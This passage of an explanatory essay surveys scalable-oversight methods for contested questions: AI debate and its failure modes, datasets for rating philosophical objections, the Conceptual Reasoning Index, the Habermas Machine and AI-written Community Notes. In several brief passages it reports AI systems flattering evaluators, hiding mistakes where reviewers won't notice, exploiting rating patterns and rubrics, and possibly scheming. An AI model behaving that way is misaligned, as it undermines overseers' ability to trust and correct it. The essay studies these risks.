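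The theorem also leaves out close questions. It applies only when the procedure, run with randomly chosen judges, would return yes more than two-thirds of the time or less than one-third. If 55 of every 100 people think installing a trampoline is landscaping, a procedure that asks one person would return yes 55% of the time, so the theorem would not cover it. A procedure that takes the majority view of 101 people would return yes about 84% of the time, so the theorem would cover it. But taking the majority view changes the question from whether this is landscaping to whether most people think so, and a small shift in opinion could now reverse the answer.

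Irving and colleagues also suggested that in such cases the judge could reward a debater for admitting that a question has no clear answer, as long as the debater can defend the admission against an opponent who says that it does. An AI system could then win the trampoline debate by showing that the word is ambiguous. It is difficult to set a standard of proof that keeps debaters from pleading ignorance every time.

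### Judges who share a mistake

Asking more people cancels out random mistakes but not mistakes that most people make. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in this kind of oversight. Irving and colleagues had the same worry, particularly about moral questions, and wondered whether a debate could talk people out of mistaken moral feelings. The worry makes sense only if something other than a judge's first reaction decides what is right. That standard might be the judge's view after hearing every argument, but a bias could survive that too.

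Stability gives some protection against judges' errors. If the judges approve 66 of 99 papers as supporting a claim, 16 of those approvals can be wrong and a majority of the papers will still support it. If 17 are wrong, the claim is false, and the debate may endorse it anyway. Scattered errors will rarely be that numerous, but a bias shared by the judges could affect every paper of a certain kind.

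AI systems may also learn to exploit such biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing safety research over to AI, argues that training concentrates a system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. According to a forum post of the same title, debate may fail partly because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a source of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave flawed human judgment as an open problem, as does the earlier paper on doubly-efficient debate.

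### Can a legal or moral claim be split?

All these guarantees need a way to divide a claim into parts so that a false claim has at least one false part, which someone has a known chance of finding. Legal claims sometimes come divided this way. The statute in the tenant's case lists three conditions for withholding rent: an unfit home, written notice, and a reasonable time for repairs. If one condition were not met, she would have no right to withhold rent, and a judge who checked one condition at random would have a one in three chance of choosing the unmet one.

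That figure depends on the list being complete. If the list omits the rule about paying withheld rent into a separate account, the chance of exposing a breach of that rule is zero, however many times the judge checks.

Theorists differ in how stable they take legal arguments to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name legal arguments and empirical science as cases where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion and ρ should be small. The earlier paper on doubly-efficient debate, by some of the same researchers, mentions contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions. Each description seems right for some legal work. A finding that a site manager had authority to order changes may rest on a dozen emails, any of which could be unreliable, while the meaning of the contract may depend on two words.

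Questions are often contested because the considerations are finely balanced, and Bob may reject a finely balanced argument as too sensitive. Alice could therefore lose whichever side she takes. The arbitrator would learn from this that neither side had offered an argument robust enough to rely on, but would still have to decide the case.

Moral claims are harder to divide. Even if the debaters in the dispute over the nurses agreed on all the facts, they would need a rule for weighing those facts against a nurse's freedom to refuse, and both sides would have to accept the rule before the debate began. If they can't agree on one, they can ask the judge whether the benefit to patients justifies the dismissals. The judge can answer in one step, and the answer counts as correct under the theorem, but the judge is then answering the hospital's original question.

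## Rating philosophical and moral arguments

When a debate depends on whether protecting patients justifies dismissing a nurse, the judge can rely only on arguments. It would help to know whether people can at least tell a good argument from a bad one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, explained in a 2025 essay why such arguments are hard to rate. He wants AI systems to do research on AI safety, which is much easier to arrange if people can tell whether the research is good. In some fields, people evaluate work by a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science requires more judgment about whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean, but scientists can run another experiment or check the mathematics. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, without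 ever seeing the answer. His examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates.

Carlsmith thinks that people have a fairly weak record of evaluating philosophical and moral arguments. They have made progress in philosophy and politics, but they disagree more widely and for longer than experimental scientists do. Even the goal of matching the best human experts is unclear when the experts disagree about whose work is good. A human colleague is usually trying to do good research, while an AI system may have learned to flatter its evaluators, so the evaluators have to rely more on the text. Carlsmith isn't sure how much it would help to divide the work up or have AI systems debate it. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way.

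Ethics may be harder still. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith considers whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to that case, but people may care a great deal that an AI system extends them in the way they would endorse, even if they can't describe it in advance. He adds that different people might endorse different ways, even after careful reflection.

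### Rating objections instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to work around the lack of agreed answers by having people rate objections rather than conclusions. They study conceptual questions, which are roughly the contested questions on which people can make progress by considering arguments. A rater reads a short text that defends a position, then reads one objection to it and rates how much the objection weakens it.

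Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, or that adding up well-being breaks down if the universe contains an infinite amount of it. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, and probably also that the first is more central to the theory and the second is harder to dispute. If Alice had said she was discussing only finite cases, the objection about infinity would be nearly irrelevant, whatever anyone thinks of utilitarianism.

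Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical proof that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their major disputes, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important. They also note that textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on several scales:

- **Centrality** is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
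- **Strength** is how far the objection succeeds in refuting those claims.
- **Correctness** is the proportion of the objection that is true.
- **Clarity** is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the objection means.
- **Dead weight** is the proportion of the text that adds nothing to the argument, so a low score is better.

Raters also record whether the objection sticks to a single issue, and they give it an overall rating, for which they multiply strength by centrality and then adjust the result for insight, clarity and mistakes.

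Some of these definitions are precise enough to calculate with. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. An objection that refuted X would lower the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so the objection's centrality is about one-third.

An objection can be correct but weak, if all its statements are true but do no harm to the position, or strong but partly incorrect, if it refutes the position completely and then adds a false remark. Raters give no credit for strength to an appeal to authority, such as the statement that most philosophers reject a theory. That rule suits philosophy, but anyone using the scales for legal arguments would have to change it, because a binding precedent is an authority and may decide the case.

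### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Since David Hume, many philosophers have held that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One position in the dataset is that two premises are enough to do this: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. On this position, both premises are purely descriptive, since the first is that someone holds a belief and the second is that a set of beliefs is true.

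The objection that the first premise already contains an "ought" fails, because the word appears only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept that she disagrees, so the premise makes no moral claim.

A better objection is to the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. That premise implies that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the argument already had an "ought" among its premises.

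The table gives the ratings by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order.

| Rating | Objection to the first premise | Objection to the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
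| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Both objections conclude that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought", so someone who checked only the conclusion would treat them alike. Their ratings, however, are at opposite ends of the scale. Claude Opus 4 gave the failed objection 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, after reasoning very little about whether a reported belief counts as a moral claim.

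Even the perfect scores can be challenged. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise only describes how accurate one woman is, and that a person with no moral views could accept it on the word of a reliable witness. A philosopher convinced by that reply would rate the second objection's strength below 1.00.

### Why raters multiply strength by centrality

If an objection targets claims that provide half of a position's support, and refutes 60% of them, the position loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its support. The product estimates how much the objection weakens the position overall.

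Multiplying also removes a disagreement that doesn't matter. Another position in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The objection describes a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. She would most naturally approve both A and B. But if C can't win and B might beat A, she should approve only A, so she has to think strategically.

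Cooper gave this objection 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of their scores are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave an overall rating of 0.35. Raters can often take the target of an objection to be either a narrow claim, which it refutes, or the whole position, which it only weakens. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters or score models. As in the argument maps that compute a verdict, the product is calculated exactly, but from scores that are judgments.

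### Eight hours of discussion

The 2025 paper describes a dataset of 951 objections to 442 positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the objections. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections, and five other people each rated fewer, for a total of 1,458 ratings. Rating a short position and objection took about 5 to 15 minutes.

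The researchers measured the gap between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences, in which the overall rating usually counts for half and the product of strength and centrality for a fifth. On the 209 objections that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, the average gap between their ratings was 0.139. The gap between Cooper and GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.208.

For a closer test, four people independently rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument, not because the others disagreed.

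| Ratings compared with the group's final average | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The figures from after the discussion are weaker evidence than they look, because each rater's own scores went into the final average, and people who have talked for eight hours will tend to agree more whether or not they have become more accurate. The ratings from before the discussion are more informative, and they were already closer to the final average than GPT-5's were.

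Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the texts differently or had different views about how much detail an objection needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less between any two raters, though 0.3 is still a wide gap on a scale that ends at 1. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct came to agree closely on how strong the objection was. The proposal predicts this result, but it is only one case.

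Three disagreements among the raters remained large. One was about an objection to the position that poverty doesn't make people less free because only interference by others can. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and another's are removed by the government at birth, it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison. Another disagreement was about a plan to relocate households to mix ethnic groups, and the objection that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a plan would already have taken that right into account. In the third case, each side found the other's reading of the text implausible.

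### One index from three tests

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) announced a larger version of the dataset. The new version, called LMCA, contains 1,461 objections to 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines a model's score on LMCA (weighted 60%) with its scores on two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench (weighted 20% each).

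On LMCA, the model rates the objections. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because human ratings are noisy.

A model might also score well without understanding the arguments. In the 2025 dataset, the researchers warned, long objections they had written themselves were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak, so a judge could rate many of them correctly by recognizing the style. If a developer used the ratings for training, a model could learn to exploit such patterns, much as models exploited the medical rubrics.

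ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. It contains nearly 14,000 constraints written by AI models, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked by hand.

DTBench tests decision theory, particularly situations where someone can predict an agent's choice or the agent is dealing with copies of itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. These averages are simple arithmetic, but philosophers still disagree about whether they are a good reason to leave the $1,000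 behind, since the predictor has already filled the boxes when you choose.

According to Epoch AI, DTBench separates 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, from 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Only the 407 count towards the index. An attitude question from a similar set, given in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), is whether two exact copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other should cooperate or defect.

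The highest possible score on both ACCoRD and DTBench is 100, or very close to it, so the best possible index score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6. Index scores had risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and several companies have released stronger models since August, so the top score is probably higher now. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test is no longer very useful for comparing the best models.

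Cooper and colleagues hope the index will encourage developers to improve this kind of reasoning, because much AI safety work depends on it. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that improving it would do more harm than good. On this view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at such reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Supporters of improving it accept that models could start scheming sooner as a result, but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh that harm.

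### Consistent beliefs can still be false

One of ACCoRD's constraints is that a model must consider a claim A at least as probable as A and another claim B both being true, or P(A) ≥ P(A and B). This has to hold because A is true whenever both claims are true. Suppose a model says there is a 20% chance that some AI system will be conscious by 2040. Another copy of the same model, asked separately, says there is a 30% chance that some AI system will be conscious by then and that a government will have given it legal rights. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and we can know this without knowing anything about machine consciousness.

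Passing the test shows much less, because a model that answered 50% to both questions would pass. *BaRDa* (2023), an earlier dataset, measures consistency as how often a model that accepts an inference's premises also accepts its conclusion. If it accepts the premises of 50 inferences and rejects 10 of the conclusions, its consistency is 80%. The paper notes that this measures how well beliefs fit together "regardless of what those beliefs are", so a model that accepted that cruelty is harmless, and everything that followed from it, would score 100%.

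Cooper and colleagues argue only that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people should not by default trust its reasoning on them. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that several families of models often failed consistency tests, particularly on negation. Larger models were not always more consistent, although the paper cautions that this does not make them worse reasoners overall.

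### Choosing between safety proposals

Models have done much worse when they had to compare whole pieces of research. In *TASTE*, from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

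This could be seen as support for rating objections. A judge choosing between two proposals has to weigh everything at once, including considerations nobody has written down, and Cooper and colleagues think this kind of overall verdict is harder to evaluate. But someone deciding which proposal to fund needs that verdict, and a set of well-rated objections may not provide it.

Researchers could test the two approaches together by collecting objections to each proposal in the 92 pairs, having a model rate them, and checking whether the experts usually prefer the proposal with the less damaging objections. This would help show whether rating arguments leads to better conclusions. So far, the main reason to think it does is that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments.

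### Moral reasoning under five theories

*MoReBench*, by Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), scores the moral reasoning a model writes. It contains 1,000 scenarios in which the model either advises a person or has to act by itself. For each scenario, experts listed what good reasoning should include or avoid, producing more than 23,000 criteria in all. Good reasoning should, for example, identify the moral considerations, weigh trade-offs and give a recommendation that someone could act on.

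The researchers chose moral dilemmas because more than one conclusion can be defensible. For example, a rubric for the dispute over the last intensive-care bed could require an answer to mention each patient's chance of recovery and waiting time, and to acknowledge what the patient who is turned away will lose. Two answers could meet all these criteria and give the bed to different patients.

A separate set of 150 examples tests whether models can reason within five ethical theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics. This makes part of a contested question easier to check. People who disagree about who should get the bed may still agree that an answer applying Bentham's theory must compare the total happiness each choice is likely to produce.

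A model's size and its results on mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it did on moral reasoning. Cooper and colleagues found, by contrast, that models with stronger general abilities were usually better at rating objections. The two tests involve different tasks, so both results may be right. Models also favoured some theories, particularly those of Bentham and Kant. Chiu and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of common training methods.

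MoReBench does not score which theory is correct or who should get the bed. It also doesn't test whether the written reasoning is faithful.

### Who rated the arguments

Cooper rated 1,445 of the 1,461 objections in LMCA, so a high score mostly means that a model agrees with one researcher. Her ratings also changed somewhat when she rechecked them. In the test with 52 objections, her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123. The gap fell to 0.077 after she had rechecked most of them, but before she had seen anyone else's ratings.

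The researchers try to catch mistakes. Raters discuss large disagreements, and Cooper reviews the cases where she differs most from the best AI judges. Her review could pull the human ratings towards those of the models they are supposed to test, though in the 52-objection test she felt that rereading had helped much more than seeing the models' judgments. In 2025 the researchers said they would probably have more objections rated twice. LMCA has more ratings in total than the earlier dataset, but slightly fewer per objection (1.46 compared with 1.53).

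The four main raters all worked on the project and are colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their agreement shows that they apply the rubric in similar ways, but people with similar training may share blind spots, which more ratings from the same people would not correct.

One position in the dataset holds that choosing an embryo that will grow into a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection is that choosing the embryo harms nobody, because otherwise a different child would have been born. This objection relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious arguments against it. Someone who accepts those arguments will give the objection a low rating, while someone new to the subject may find it nearly decisive. The raters tried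 to find a middle position but didn't always agree on where it was.

Cooper and colleagues reply that rating arguments "can reduce subjectivity substantially but cannot fully eliminate it". In their experience, differences in interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences over conclusions. They think longer position texts would remove some of the ambiguity, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

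Researchers could fairly easily test whether raters' own moral views affect their ratings by asking committed utilitarians and committed Kantians to rate the same objections without discussing them. If ratings matched as closely between the two groups as within each group, a Kantian would have good reason to trust a utilitarian's rating of an objection to Kant. If each group gave higher marks to objections that favoured its own side, the dataset would need to keep the two groups' ratings separate, because an average would hide the disagreement.

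## AI-written statements tested on people who disagree

Two large systems ask people with opposing views which statements they accept, a method called disagreement elicitation. The Habermas Machine drafts statements for small groups discussing public policy, and Community Notes adds corrections to posts on the social network X. AI systems now write many of those corrections.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

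Researchers at Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments used questions that divide the British public, such as whether to privatize the National Health Service or lower the voting age to 16.

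Suppose five people are discussing the voting age. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a program uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election.

The voting rule matters because a language model often writes nearly the same statement twice. For example, three people in a group of five might favour one proposal, which the model has drafted in two versions. If only first choices counted, their votes could split two to one, and the more popular version would tie with a statement that the other two people prefer. The researchers chose a rule under which near-copies don't split the vote.

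The five people then see several of the statements and rank them for themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. Each person writes a private criticism of the winner. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the group ranks those. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The second model's predictions affect only which statements people see, and people decide for themselves whether to accept them. But if the model wrongly predicts that a group will dislike a statement, the group won't see it and can't choose it.

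### Results with small groups

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

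These mediators were amateurs, and this comparison had no round of criticism, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced mediator. The system's lead was also fairly small. Criticism seems to have helped more. In three larger sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, but the system ignored them for some of the statements. People still preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

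The discussions also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person in a group of five who switches to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change.

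The statements reflected minority opinions. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and each statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of each group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. The weight measures the position a statement takes, not the reasons it includes, so a revised statement could move towards the two people who oppose votes at 16 and still omit their best argument.

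### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most participants came from an online research platform, so the researchers also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. The group met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

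Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one did not. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants, and Tessler and colleagues say it does not check facts. The change of opinion on prisons may have come from a good argument or from a confidently stated mistake about reoffending that nobody in the group could correct.

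The same team ran the assembly and the earlier experiments. Independent researchers don't seem to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay that discusses the system, notes that there has been little experimental work on AI in deliberation.

### Community Notes and the missing majority vote

Community Notes began as a small pilot in 2021. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so X uses a formula to find agreement between people who usually disagree.

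The formula predicts the rating r that rater u will give to note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
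- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once the other terms have explained what they can.

The program receives no information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, and the resulting scale runs roughly from political left to right. The program also penalizes large values. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), this penalty makes it explain as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before it credits a note as helpful.

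*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.4, rejects it if i_n is below −0.05, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The paper adds that 0.4 is best understood as the core rule rather than the only one, because X has changed the details of its system over time. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note also needs about ten ratings.

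Suppose a post states that a rise in the minimum wage led to the loss of 10,000 jobs in a region. Note A explains that the figure is a forecast made before the rise. Note B says that such rises don't lead to job losses. A hundred people of average generosity rate both notes, 80 with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 with a viewpoint of −1. This example uses a μ of 0.2 and omits the penalty on large values, which would lower both scores.

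| | Average rating, camp of 80 | Average rating, camp of 20 | Average of all ratings | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Note B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Note B has the higher average because the larger camp rates it highly, but the formula attributes much of that support to viewpoint. With an i_n of only 0.3, it predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller one, which matches the actual ratings exactly. X therefore displays note A and not note B.

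The two camps don't have to like a note equally. If the smaller camp had given note B an average of 0.2 instead of 0, the note's i_n would have reached 0.4. X has a separate filter for notes whose support comes mostly from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

Note A passes, and it corrects a point that anyone can look up. It does not address the broader question economists argue about, which is whether the rise led to job losses. AI debaters can similarly narrow a dispute to the point it depends on.

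### Mostly accurate, mostly unseen

Researchers checked a random sample of 205 Community Notes on X about COVID-19 vaccines against medical evidence and found 97% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

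*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It used an AI system to evaluate health notes that raters had found helpful, and the system disagreed with the raters about relevance for 11.7% of the notes and about correctness for 14.0%. Some of these disagreements will be the AI system's own mistakes. But two human experts reviewed 89 notes that it had marked as relevant but incorrect, and traced the errors to sources that did not support the claim, sources the writer had misread, and conclusions broader than the evidence. Lawyers' citations have the same faults, and a rater who doesn't open the link will miss them.

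X fails to display sound notes far more often than it displays bad ones. Raters reached a verdict on only 11.5% of the notes that *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) examined. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users never saw 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's AI model, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. If Grok's verdicts are reliable, notes appeared more often on inaccurate posts, but 93% of the posts it judged inaccurate had no visible note.

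Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a post from a missing note. Nobody may have written one, too few people may have rated it, only one camp may have liked it, or it may still be on its way. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that health posts typically waited six to seven hours for someone to write a note and about as long again for raters to reach a verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after two days cuts them by less than 10%.

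### Notes written by AI

X began letting AI systems write Community Notes in September 2025. It uses the division of labour proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, one system, Miller and colleagues' Community Writer, wrote 52% of them. The number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the first year or so of AI writing.

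Whether AI notes are better depends on the comparison. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

| Share of notes that reached the standard for display | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
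| Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, counting only people who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The first row probably favors the AI writers, which work from lists of posts that users have already flagged. The second row favors human writers, who can write as soon as they see a post. On posts with both AI and human notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and the human notes collected about twice as many ratings. The third row removes that advantage by recalculating the result from the same raters for each post. This leaves so few ratings that hardly any notes pass, and the difference in that row could be due to chance. But the AI notes had a significantly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18.

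Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. But on a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Most people who rated both kinds of note on the same post gave them the same rating.

Raters found the AI notes less argumentative and better sourced, but more often unnecessary. R Street Institute describes a joke post with an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from.

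Raters also stop plain errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that did not reflect Donald Trump's return to the presidency, none of which reached the public. Another AI note wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved it, but people shared screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted.

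### Learning what people will accept

The Community Writer is designed to produce notes that raters will accept, and it is also tested on whether they do. Miller and colleagues trained one of its writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will accept a draft, and the system discards drafts that aren't likely to pass. Once a note has a few ratings, sometimes only three, another model can delete it if it seems to be failing.

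X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit. The limit depends on the writer's rate, which is its accepted notes minus its rejected ones, as a share of the total. An AI writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% may submit 500. A developer therefore gains by skipping posts where a correct note would divide the raters, and those may be the posts that most need a note.

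This saves volunteers a lot of time. The Community Writer's notes used only 22% of all ratings. But if raters reward a neutral tone and a link to a news agency without reading the article, a model could learn to exploit this target, as models did with medical rubrics. The 97% accuracy figure doesn't rule this out, because it comes from notes that people wrote before any AI system was trained to please raters. Medical reviewers could repeat the study with a random sample of the Community Writer's notes.

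### When opponents agree on a mistake

Agreement between political opponents is good evidence that a note has no partisan error, because the author's opponents would have a reason to notice one. It is much weaker evidence against errors unrelated to politics. *Trust the crowd* points out that a crowd's judgment is reliable only if its members are diverse and judge independently. Contributors to Community Notes tend to be heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides, so they may all have read the same mistaken story.

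The same can happen in a group of five. Today's pension contributions mostly pay today's pensioners, but the people discussing the retirement age in the citizens' assembly might all have believed that the state invests their contributions to pay for their own pensions. A statement based on that mistake could win unanimous support, and the system has no way to detect the error.

People can also endorse the same statement but disagree about what it requires. Suppose five hospital staff discuss whether to dismiss nurses who refuse a vaccine, and all of them endorse the statement that "dismissal should be a last resort". One may mean that a nurse should be dismissed after a second warning, while another may mean that no nurse should ever be dismissed. To test for this, an organizer could describe a nurse who has refused three times, works with transplant patients and won't move to another ward,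 and ask each person separately what the statement requires. If three say she should go and two say she should stay, they still disagree despite endorsing the same statement. Tessler and colleagues asked people how strongly they endorsed each statement, but those ratings alone would not show whether people had agreed on something precise or something vague.

A correct note that one camp dislikes will usually stay hidden, however good its source. R Street Institute's figures suggest that the need for support from both camps holds back more notes than a shortage of raters does. About 22,500 AI notes in its data were undecided, and it counted only 7,040 of them as lacking ratings, which implies that one-sided support held up the rest. In some of those cases, the other camp may not have rated the note at all.

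Contributors who expect to lose may also stop saying what they think. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. If raters vote for the verdict they expect, agreement between the camps is no longer independent evidence that a note is good. The new rule may not explain the whole shift, though, because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and notes began to appear directly under posts that November.

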